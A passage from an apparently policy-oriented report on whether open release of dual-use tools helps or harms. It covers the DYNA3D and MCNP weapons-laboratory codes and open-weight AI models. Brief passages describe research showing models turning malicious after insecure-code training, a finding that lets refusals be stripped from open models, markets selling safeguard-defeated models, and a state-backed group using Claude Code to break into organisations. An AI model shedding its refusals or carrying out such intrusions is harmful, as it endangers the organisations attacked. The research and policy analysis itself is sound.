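A structural-impact code calculates how an object bends and breaks when it hits something. The engineer divides the object into thousands or millions of small pieces, called elements, and the program calculates the forces on each. If a 1-kilogram piece of a car is moving at 15 metres a second and the metal in front pushes back with a force of 10,000 newtons, then in one microsecond the piece slows by 0.01 metres a second and moves forward about 0.015 millimetres. The program moves every piece in this way, works out how far the metal between them has stretched or buckled, calculates the new forces and repeats these steps.

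Each time step has to be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, which is about a microsecond for 5 millimetres of steel. A frontal car crash lasts around 80 milliseconds, so simulating one takes about 80,000 steps.

A particle-transport code simulates how radiation, such as neutrons, moves through matter. MCNP does this by the Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to simulate chance events. Suppose neutrons in a shield travel 5 centimetres on average between collisions. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.3, and moves the neutron 5 × −ln(0.3), or about 6 centimetres, before it hits an atom. It then uses a second random number and measured probabilities to select whether the atom absorbs the neutron, deflects it, or splits and releases more. If 200 of a million simulated neutrons get through, the program estimates that the shield lets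 through about 0.02 per cent of neutrons, with a statistical error of about 7 per cent of that figure.

The same method shows whether each generation of neutrons in a piece of uranium is larger than the one before. A bomb designer needs each generation to be larger, and the designer of a fuel store needs it to be smaller.

### DYNA3D, from bombs to car crashes

John Hallquist, an engineer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, wrote the first version of DYNA3D in 1976. According to Benson's *The History of LS-DYNA®* (2007), the laboratory was designing a bomb that would hit the ground at about 40 metres a second after a low-altitude drop, and had no program to simulate the impact in three dimensions. Hargrave and Smith, in *Using the Computer and DYNA3D to Save Lives* (2001), instead trace the code to underground nuclear explosions and missile attacks on hardened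 silos. Benson's account is more reliable because he worked on DYNA3D with Hallquist from 1984.

Although the bomb never entered service, the DYNA3D code spread. Livermore issued a manual for public distribution in August 1976. Two years later, after a request from France for the source code, the laboratory put DYNA3D in the public domain without restrictions. *Making jet engines fail, life jackets float, and cars crash by computer*, a 1994 article in The Christian Science Monitor, explained that the laboratory's simulations of actual weapons were classified but the code was not. Livermore could therefore publish its method of calculation without revealing the design of a bomb.

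By 1988 Livermore had sent out about 600 tapes containing DYNA3D and five related programs, and Hallquist had advised some 60 companies and other organisations. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, encouraged such consulting at the time. Two companies began selling software built on DYNA3D, and Benson says their marketing drew more attention to the free version. According to Netlib's *DYNA3D*, an undated listing that mentions mid-1990s supercomputers, more than 400 US companies were using the code.

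Hallquist left at the start of 1989 to found Livermore Software Technology Corporation (LSTC), and the laboratory then stopped releasing new versions to the public. Benson does not explain the decision. He advised LSTC for years, so he is not a neutral source, but Hargrave and Smith confirm in a US highway agency's magazine that by 2001 only the laboratory and authorised collaborators could use Livermore's version.

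The decision came too late to withhold much. LSTC had built LS-DYNA on the public code. That code grew from 50,000 lines to nearly two million by 2001, according to FEA Information Company's *FEA Information International News* (2001), a newsletter published for LSTC. The same issue lists distributors for Russia and India as well as for US allies. Several universities began using Livermore's version for the highway agency's crash research in 1994, but by 1996 all had switched to LS-DYNA because it could do more.

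The engineering company Ansys bought LSTC in 2019 for $775 million, according to LLNL's *California Success Stories* (2022). Ansys' *Automotive Applications* describes LS-DYNA as the main crash-analysis tool at over 80 per cent of the world's major carmakers. This figure comes from the vendor, but the purchase price also suggests wide commercial use.

### What carmakers saved

The largest claim about DYNA3D's benefits comes from Livermore, which wants recognition for the code and so is not an ideal judge of its value. LLNL's *Big Ideas Labs Looks at DYNA3D* (2024) credits the code with saving the car industry billions of dollars but does not explain the calculation. The laboratory had also valued the code in a 37-page report by Walter and Bellsaw (1993), *Survey to determine the value of DYNA*.

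Benson gives an example that outsiders can check, based on 1999 data for the Ford Mondeo. Ford crashed 150 prototypes over five years, or 30 a year, at an average cost of $250,000 each. If simulation could replace 30 per cent of them, Ford would crash about ten fewer prototypes a year and save $2.5 million annually, or $12.5 million over the car's five-year development. Saving $2 billion would take 160 such models, and the world's carmakers could easily have developed that many since the 1980s. The laboratory's claim is therefore plausible, although Benson's figure leaves out the cost of computers, software licences and engineers.

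Small firms could benefit too. US Electricar, an electric car maker, used DYNA3D to try five battery tray designs before testing one in a real crash. The work took two weeks and cost about $25,000, whereas the company would otherwise have expected to spend six months and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Engineers still needed real crashes to check the results. Hargrave and Smith warn that a capable engineer without special training could not use the code successfully, so here too firms needed skilled people as well as the software.

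Simulation probably also saved lives, but nobody has established how many. The Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation* attributes the long fall in American road deaths largely to seat belts and knowledge gained from simulations. Seat belts, better roads and simulation all spread over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

These figures also don't isolate the benefit of giving the code away. Jerry Goudreau, who led the Livermore group behind DYNA3D, estimated in 1994 that the code would have taken another 10 to 20 years to develop without military funding, but he was describing the value of the funding. If Livermore had licensed DYNA3D to one company in 1978, carmakers might have had a crash simulator nearly as soon, at a higher price. Free release made it easier for many companies to try the code before anyone knew it would be good for cars. Benson thinks commercial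 programs of the time lacked its method and its speed on supercomputers.

DYNA3D is the most successful of the codes that Livermore gave away. DYNA2D and NIKE3D, which the laboratory sent out on the same tapes, are hardly known outside engineering.

### Weapons work with a public code

DYNA3D remained useful for weapons work after its release. In *Overview of Crash and Impact Analysis at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, Logan and Tokarz (1993) describe using it and related codes to study missiles in a crashing aircraft, weapons that pierce a ship's deck, and a submarine hull tearing in an underwater blast. They found close parallels between submarine hulls and pressed car panels, and between penetrating weapons and the lightweight rails that absorb energy in a car crash. Improvements made for one purpose often helped the other, so Livermore's weapons designers benefited from what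 they learned from carmakers.

Foreign weapons designers could have benefited in the same way. There is no public measure of whether they did, and one would be hard to produce because a simulation leaves no trace outside the computer that runs it. Security companies, by contrast, can find a server running Cobalt Strike by scanning the internet. The absence of known misuse is therefore weaker evidence that DYNA3D wasn't misused than it would be for a hacking tool.

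Any military gain was probably limited to better conventional weapons and sturdier casings. DYNA3D can predict whether a bomb survives hitting the ground, but it can't show how to make one explode with a nuclear yield. Designers simulate the explosion with hydrocodes, which are so called because metal flows like a liquid under enough pressure. Benson noted in the LSTC newsletter that most hydrocodes from the defence laboratories were unavailable outside the Department of Energy, even though some had pioneered techniques that DYNA3D used.

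### MCNP and its licence

Los Alamos National Laboratory developed MCNP in the 1970s from programs that dated back to the 1940s. Engineers use it to design reactors and radiation shields, to keep stored nuclear fuel from starting a chain reaction, and to plan some medical uses of radiation. Its only distributor is the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

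Applicants register with RSICC and accept a single-user licence. LANL's *How To Get The MCNP Code* says that US citizens may ask for either the source code or only the compiled program, and advises others to ask for the compiled program "to avoid possible delays in approval". The encryption rules of the 1990s made a similar distinction.

MCNP falls under Part 810, the Department of Energy's rule on assistance to foreign nuclear programmes. An appendix to the rule lists countries the department has approved in advance. According to RSICC, the department reviews requests from citizens of any other country and requests to send software there, and this policy covers every code the centre distributes. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston could therefore face a review that an American classmate would not.

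Los Alamos also screens people who want to learn to use the code. Its *MCNP® Online Class Registration* (2021) asks applicants to list all their citizenships, and has spaces for staff to record a check against lists of barred people and the date of any export approval or refusal. This screening limits access to instruction, which would help even someone with a pirated copy of the code.

MCNP has been widely distributed despite its licence. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), a conference paper from Oak Ridge, reports more than 23,000 copies distributed since 2010. About half went to US universities and to organisations whose sponsors fund the centre. More than 6,000 copies, or over 27 per cent, went to foreign organisations in approved countries.

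Demand rose in the 2024 fiscal year, when RSICC sent out 5,027 software packages, including 3,029 copies of MCNP (RSICC, 2025). The year before, it sent 3,861 packages, including 1,682 copies of MCNP. Packages for universities rose only from 1,484 to 1,530, so new academic users cannot account for much of the increase. Some of it may come from existing users ordering a newer version.

These figures are not a measure of the harm the restriction causes, because they count only successful applicants. There are no systematic figures on how long applicants wait or what research they abandon, so Los Alamos's warning about delays is the clearest evidence of a burden. Nobody has measured how the restriction on MCNP affects later research, as Williams did for Celera's restrictions on its gene data.

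### Geant4 and OpenMC

Anyone refused a copy of MCNP can now download an open alternative, Geant4. An international collaboration that included CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, released it in December 1998. Physicists use it to simulate the detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and other scientists use it to study radiotherapy and the effects of radiation on spacecraft. Users have to build their own programs from its components, and it was not designed mainly for reactors.

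OpenMC is a closer substitute. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing it in 2011 to simulate nuclear reactors, and published it under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. It tracks neutrons and photons, and can calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. The Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory now helps develop it, so the department supports an open code that can do much of what one of its restricted codes does. Part 810 allows this because it exempts publicly available technology.

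Neither program requires registration, so there is no count of users to compare with RSICC's. But the 3,029 copies of MCNP in 2024 show that open substitutes did not end demand for the restricted code. MCNP handles more kinds of particle than OpenMC and has decades of published tests. A company that wants a regulator to accept its reactor design has good reason to use a code the regulator already knows, even if a free one gives the same answer.

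OpenMC could replace MCNP more easily in a secret weapons programme than at a reactor company, because the programme has no regulator to satisfy. Large states did not need to wait for OpenMC, since Russia's Kurchatov Institute and China's Tsinghua University wrote their own Monte Carlo codes, MCU and RMC. The restriction on MCNP may have delayed smaller countries and individuals before 2011, but since then it can't have withheld much of the basic capability.

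Restricting a code may still have other uses. Refusing a licence denies a user updates and official training. RSICC describes its records as a way for the US government to monitor the use of American nuclear technology, much as export licensing let officials see what encryption companies were making. An unusual request might reveal a foreign programme's interests. But this monitoring works less well on users with something to hide, because a careful programme would use an open code and leave no record.

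### Code, data and nuclear material

The code is probably the least important barrier to a nuclear weapon. A simple weapon evidently does not require MCNP, since the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India had all tested nuclear explosives by 1974, before Los Alamos gave MCNP its name. They did their own calculations, mostly on computers far weaker than a modern phone.

Building a nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large and expensive facilities to produce. Governments guard their stocks, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian material stays in civilian use. Unlike software, nuclear material cannot be copied, so controls on it still work after a code has become public. Opportunistic misusers almost never obtain this material. A licence on MCNP therefore most easily stops the people who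 are least able to build a weapon with it.

The data matters more than the code, but much of it is public too. A transport code needs tables of how likely neutrons are to collide with each kind of atom, and national laboratories publish such tables for anyone to download. Engineers also need experiments to check their results against. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an international body, describes hundreds of such experiments in a handbook that it supplies to authorised requesters. A state without the handbook could do its own experiments if it had the nuclear material.

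The most sensitive information concerns what happens inside an exploding weapon, where material heats up, moves and changes density within millionths of a second. MCNP and OpenMC are designed for objects that hold nearly still, so they cannot simulate this on their own. The United States simulates it with hydrocodes, which it can check against the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests. Keeping the codes and test results secret probably slows a state that already has nuclear material and wants smaller or more powerful weapons. The public cannot judge how much, because the codes, the test data and most of the intelligence on foreign programmes are classified.

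## What open-weight models have done so far

Secrecy makes it hard to judge what restricting the weapons codes achieved. The effects of open-weight models are also hard to judge, because nobody can see most of what people do with their copies. Several organisations regularly download the models and measure what they can do, so there is much better evidence about their capabilities than about the benefit or harm they have caused.

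### How far open models trail

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch's researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. They recalculated the index many times from resampled scores and, leniently, counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If they had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

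The true lag may be even longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Closed developers also do not release some of their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

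Whether the gap between open and closed models seems to be growing or shrinking also depends on how each lag is dated. DeepSeek's R1 reached one benchmark threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. *How far behind are open models?* discusses whether to count this as the lag in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or at some later date.

AISI measured hacking skill in two ways. It first gave the models 70 short tasks at four levels, from novice to expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. AISI then tested them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has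 few such simulations. The simulations also have no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-guarded company.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and found it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

| Ability | Tester | Open models tested | Lag |
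|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Hacking | AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
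| Hacking | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, comes from a different test than AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. But the gap could widen. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open models would repeat them.

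Other groups took about as long to replace AlphaFold 3. Leading language models cost far more to train than protein predictors, so low training costs cannot be the only reason rivals catch up within months.

### Who can run Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and published the weights eleven days later. In between, people could use the model only through Moonshot's own services. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company was working out technical details with hosting firms and the programmers who maintain the software for running such models. The delay resembled a staged release, but it gave defenders no special access. AISI planned to test K3's hacking skills once the weights were public, too late for a worrying result to prevent their release.

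Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. One user reported on the company's Hugging Face page that they had run it on 16, in two servers. Each chip had 141 gigabytes of memory, and a sixteenth of the 1.56-terabyte model takes up about 98, which left some room for the calculations. The user had to solve several networking and software problems, and gave up on one of the two main programs for running the model.

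The system produced about 17 tokens (word fragments) a second for a single request, so a 512-token reply took about half a minute. With 54 requests at once, it produced 147 tokens a second in total, or fewer than three per request. At that rate, a million tokens would take 1.9 hours. Renting the 16 chips at an assumed but realistic $3 an hour each would bring the cost to about $91, compared with the $15 Moonshot charges. The user's system had not reached its maximum speed, so a better-tuned one would narrow the difference, but most people would still save money by using a host.

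Running K3 privately therefore makes sense mainly for people who need to keep their data in-house, want to alter the model, or want to use it without being monitored. At first, only organisations with a cluster of servers, or the money and skill to rent one, could run it this way.

Smaller models lower the hardware barrier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, an amateur with a gaming computer waits up to about a year after a capability first appears in the best models, while a well-equipped group can run it after four to seven months. Hardware therefore delays many opportunistic misusers, but also scientists with small budgets.

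### Downloads and results

Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download a new copy every time it restarts, while a thousand people can rent access to one hosted copy without downloading anything.

Scientific papers provide better evidence because researchers usually report which models they used. In *The rapid growth of AI foundation model usage in science*, Ana Trišović and colleagues (2025) looked for actual use rather than citations and found that open-weight models dominated. Models that process images were more common than language models. Scientists also used much smaller models than developers were building. The median new model was about eight times as large as the median model in scientific use in 2013, and 26 times as large in 2024. Papers that used larger models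 received more citations, but this may be because well-funded groups had both bigger computers and more prominent papers.

It is harder to find discoveries that depended on open weights. In October 2025 Google and Yale University described C2S-Scale, a model of cell behaviour built on Google's open-weight Gemma. The model predicted that a drug called silmitasertib would make some tumours more visible to the immune system if a weak immune signal was already present. In laboratory cells, the drug and the signal together increased the marker that immune cells detect by about 50 per cent. This was an early step towards a treatment, and it is weak evidence for public release because Google owned Gemma and could have shared it with Yale privately.

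The case is stronger in safety research, some of which is impossible without the weights. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They showed this in open-weight models and in GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service. Outsiders could discover the problem through an API, but they needed weights to examine its cause. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then studied small open-weight models and found an internal pattern linked to the behaviour. Suppressing that pattern made the models behave better.

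Such research can also help people misuse models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that 13 open chat models shared a simple internal mechanism for refusing harmful requests. Their work showed safety researchers how fragile refusals were, but it also gave people who wanted a model without refusals a way to remove them.

Hospitals may be unable to send patient records to an outside company, so they could benefit from a good model that runs on their own machines. In 2025 a team at Harvard Medical School tested GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 3.1 on 70 difficult published cases. Llama included the correct diagnosis in 70 per cent of its answers and GPT-4 in 64 per cent, a difference of about four cases that could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that a hospital could keep its data private without losing much accuracy, but the models were tested on written cases, not on patients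 being treated.

The leading American AI companies don't offer their services in countries such as Russia and Cuba. In January 2026 Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use at 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. But DeepSeek also offers a free hosted chatbot, so these figures don't show how many people benefited from its published weights.

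Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in 2025 that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by choosing open models where they perform about as well as closed ones. Customers had not yet made these savings, and the estimate relies on benchmark scores, which may overstate how well open models perform.

Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its head, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The history of published exploits supports Papadatos, since organisations that patched late gained little from new defensive tools.

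### Image generators and sexual abuse

Image generators caused measurable harm within little more than a year. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in August 2022. In the autumn of 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it removed, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke UK law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

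Open release contributed to this. The IWF observed that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where no company could detect them.

Offenders later made videos too. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Its analysts thought that offenders had made some of them by adapting freely available models, but the totals don't separate videos made with open models from those made with hosted ones. The totals also depend partly on where the IWF looked and what people reported, and one offender can produce hundreds of files. Better searching alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the increase doesn't measure growth in the number of offenders.

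One type of misuse is easier to attribute to open weights. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable variants of image models made to imitate particular individuals, 96 per cent of whom were women. Many of the variants were meant for making sexual images, and people had downloaded the full set almost 15 million times. Every variant was an altered open model, so this trade could not have existed in the same form without published weights. The findings support Kapoor and colleagues' earlier judgement that open models added considerably to the risk of such images.

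A closed model can do the same harm if its developer allows it. From late December 2025, users of the social network X got its hosted chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The IWF counts only images that its analysts found criminal, so its figures are not comparable with these. Grok's owner restricted the feature within weeks, after governments objected, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion because it had already released the weights.

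### Cyberattacks with open models and resold access

In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 without creating new kinds of attack. It expected most groups, apart from the most capable states, to rely on commercial and open models. By July 2026 researchers saw criminals adopting AI more readily. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that open models were approaching the hacking skills of closed ones, and that underground markets were selling access to models whose safeguards had been defeated.

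For a while, defenders' use of AI was easier to see than attackers'. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, Britain's cyber chief, Richard Horne, noted that Linux kernel programmers alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

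Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The two statements are compatible if attackers were using AI to exploit weaknesses such as forgotten passwords and exposed systems, and rarely the newly discovered flaws Horne had in mind.

The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion. Security specialists designed these frameworks, like Metasploit and Cobalt Strike before them, to test networks. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers"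 (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

A reseller gives its customers access to somebody else's hosted model, often a closed one. The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models, so it is unclear how far attacks would have fallen if nobody had published a capable open model. Price would have been one obstacle to switching to a closed model. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Safeguards hardly hindered the open models in those tests.

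The NCSC judged that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing they could not already get. Good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents also generated so much network activity that defenders could easily detect them. But faster and cheaper attacks can still do more harm, even with old methods. If an attacker can try ten times as many companies for the same money, they may break into ten times as many badly protected ones.

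Nobody has published the number of extra victims. Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some security firms had run out of capacity and blamed AI for the rise in attacks, while others disagreed.

Attackers have misused closed models directly too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its hosted Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company could investigate the group and ban its accounts.

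Developers of closed models can see misuse, so misuse of those models is reported more often. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only what happens on its own models and that skilled attackers may use open ones to avoid being watched. Comparing reported cases would therefore make open models look safer than they are. Anthropic's data also suggest that AI has let some low-skilled attackers work at the technical level of far more capable ones. Metasploit and Cobalt Strike did not do this for people who could not understand the results.

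### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it by training copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open models, but it was not a large advance over them. OpenAI concluded that the added risk was small enough to publish the model.

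Third-party scores are consistent with the second finding. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, below both DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 (142.2) and Alibaba's Qwen3 of July 2025 (145.8). The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the index does not measure dangerous skills specifically. Still, the scores provide no evidence that gpt-oss gave attackers more capability than models they could already download.

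OpenAI's approach improves on testing only the finished product, because people who download a model can change it. Two limits follow from the older cases. First, a developer can test only with the tools available at the time, and new agent software or a cheaper laboratory technique can later make the same weights more useful, as advances in DNA synthesis did for the horsepox genome. Second, comparing each model with existing ones can let through a series of models that each add only a little.

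In 2026 governments ran the public tests of the strongest Chinese open models, after the models had been released. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with. But GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant than other Chinese open models to attempts to hijack it or talk it out of its safeguards. These tests could inform defenders and later developers, but they came too late to affect the decision to publish GLM-5.2.

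### A short record

The harms that appeared quickly needed little besides a computer. Offenders could make abuse images at home as soon as they had an image generator, and attackers could use an AI agent against companies that were already poorly protected. No publicly known attack has used an open-weight model to make a biological or chemical weapon, which would also require materials, equipment and practical skill.

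That absence is weak evidence about current models. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and nearly two years without such an attack rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 80 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have been public for about half a year or less, which is too short to rule out anything useful.

The best models are also still improving. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. AISI has so far always found closed models the most capable, so if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, people could download one with similar skills by the middle of 2027.

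## Comparing the cases: when did openness help more than it harmed?

Openness probably did more good than harm for encryption, genome data, AlphaFold 2 and DYNA3D. The balance is unclear for packaged attack tools such as Metasploit. For open image generators, the harm is much better documented than any benefit. The table compares the tools on six properties that might explain these differences.

| Tool | Substitutes if withheld | What a misuser also needs | Mainly protective? | Can others patch or screen against the harm? | Evidence of benefit | Evidence of misuse |
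|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Many for specialists, few in everyday software | Very little | Yes | Hardly, though police can find other evidence | Weak, with large assumptions | Fair, from wiretap counts |
| Genome data and pipelines | Few for unique data, many for programs | Laboratory and skill | Partly | Yes, by screening DNA orders | Strong | Weak for attacks, better for surveillance |
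| Protein software | Rival programs within 4 to 8 months | Laboratory, DNA and skill | Partly | Yes, by screening DNA orders | Strong for research, weak for medicines | No known attack, short record |
| Security-testing tools | Many, including pirated copies | Skill and a vulnerable target | No, they help both sides | Partly, by patching targets | Weak | Good counts, no baseline |
| Weapons-laboratory codes | Several for MCNP, unclear for hydrocodes | Nuclear material, for a nuclear weapon | No | Yes, by guarding the material | Fair for DYNA3D | None public, hard to observe |
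| Open language models | Rival models, often within months | Computing power, plus a laboratory for biology | No, they help both sides | Partly | Early and thin | Partial |
| Open image generators | Photo editing and some hosted models | A home computer | No | Hardly, since websites can only remove images afterwards | Thin | Good counts |

Seven tools are too few to separate the effects of six properties, so we can use the table to suggest explanations but not to test them. Comparisons within a single case, such as Williams's comparison of genes that were and weren't covered by Celera's contract, are better evidence.

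Recorded harm is rare when misusing the software also requires a laboratory or nuclear material, but it came quickly when a computer was enough. Encryption is an exception because, although it requires almost nothing else, it mainly protects the people who use it. The worst tools to release openly seem to be those that require little else and protect hardly anyone, and image generators fit that description best. AI agents for hacking also require little else, but defenders can use them too.

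The need for complements also limits defenders. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on finding software flaws with AI, points out that open weights replace a hosting company's fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking. A cheap model can cost a security team more overall if it reports more nonexistent flaws, because somebody has to check each report.

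Substitutes are harder to interpret because, when widespread, they reduce both the benefit and the harm of a release. Supporters of openness often argue that a release does no harm if attackers can get the same thing elsewhere, but if everyone can, the release also does little good. Celera's contract did so much damage because users had no other source for the genes. By contrast, Chai-1 had been available for two months when DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 to academics. The balance between benefit and harm depends on whether attackers or defenders find the substitutes sooner.

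None of the cases has strong evidence of both benefit and misuse, so the verdicts on the older tools rest on incomplete evidence. Newer work has not filled the gap. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with the tools people already have, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well most downstream measures work against AI risks.

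### What makes publication favour attack or defence

Publishing the same kind of knowledge can protect people in one field and endanger them in another. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that decide which side gains more. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, summarise five of them:

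- whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway
- whether they can understand and apply it
- how many more people will work on a defence once the knowledge is public
- whether an effective defence exists
- how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A government agency may already have it, and a complete novice may be unable to apply it. The criminals Litvak described fall between these extremes, since they could adapt published tools but would struggle to pay for their own.

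For ordinary software flaws, most of the factors favour defence. Attackers often find these flaws independently, and automatic updates can deliver a complete fix to millions of computers.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with other kinds of dangerous knowledge, including a weakness in mechanical locks. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to make a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. A software company can patch a flaw overnight, but a landlord has to pay for new locks. Developing a vaccine against a new pathogen can take even longer, often years, and no similar fix would protect a city from a nuclear explosion.

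AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosure often helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the same may not be true of AI. Some misuse of AI has no technical fix, and countering it would require changes in how people and institutions behave. They tentatively conclude that publication will favour attackers more as AI models become more capable and complex.

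The record since 2020 supports the warning for some uses more than others. No patch can protect a person's face from an image generator. But when an AI agent breaks into a company through an old software flaw, the company could have installed the existing patch, so norms from computer security still make sense. How far those norms apply to AI therefore depends mostly on the target of the attack.

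### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the question about substitutes as a calculation. In it, a laboratory with a dual-use model can either publish the weights now or keep control of them. Three groups would use the model: sophisticated adversaries, defenders spread across many organisations, and opportunistic misusers.

If the laboratory withholds the model, each group may still get a substitute by building one, stealing one, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a rival's release. Commey assumes that a group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ. If λ is 0.70 a year, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4 years. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which starts at 1 and falls towards zero.

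If the laboratory publishes the weights, every group gets the model at once, but at time t this matters only to a group that would otherwise still have no substitute. If having the model adds q units of capability to such a group, release therefore raises a group's expected capability at time t by q × e^(−λt). The table sets q to 1 for every group and uses Commey's illustrative rates for adversaries and defenders.

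| Group | λ per year | Average wait for a substitute | Added after one year | Added after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunistic misusers | Close to 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Open release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, because defenders are slower to find a substitute. It helps opportunistic misusers most, because they would hardly look for one.

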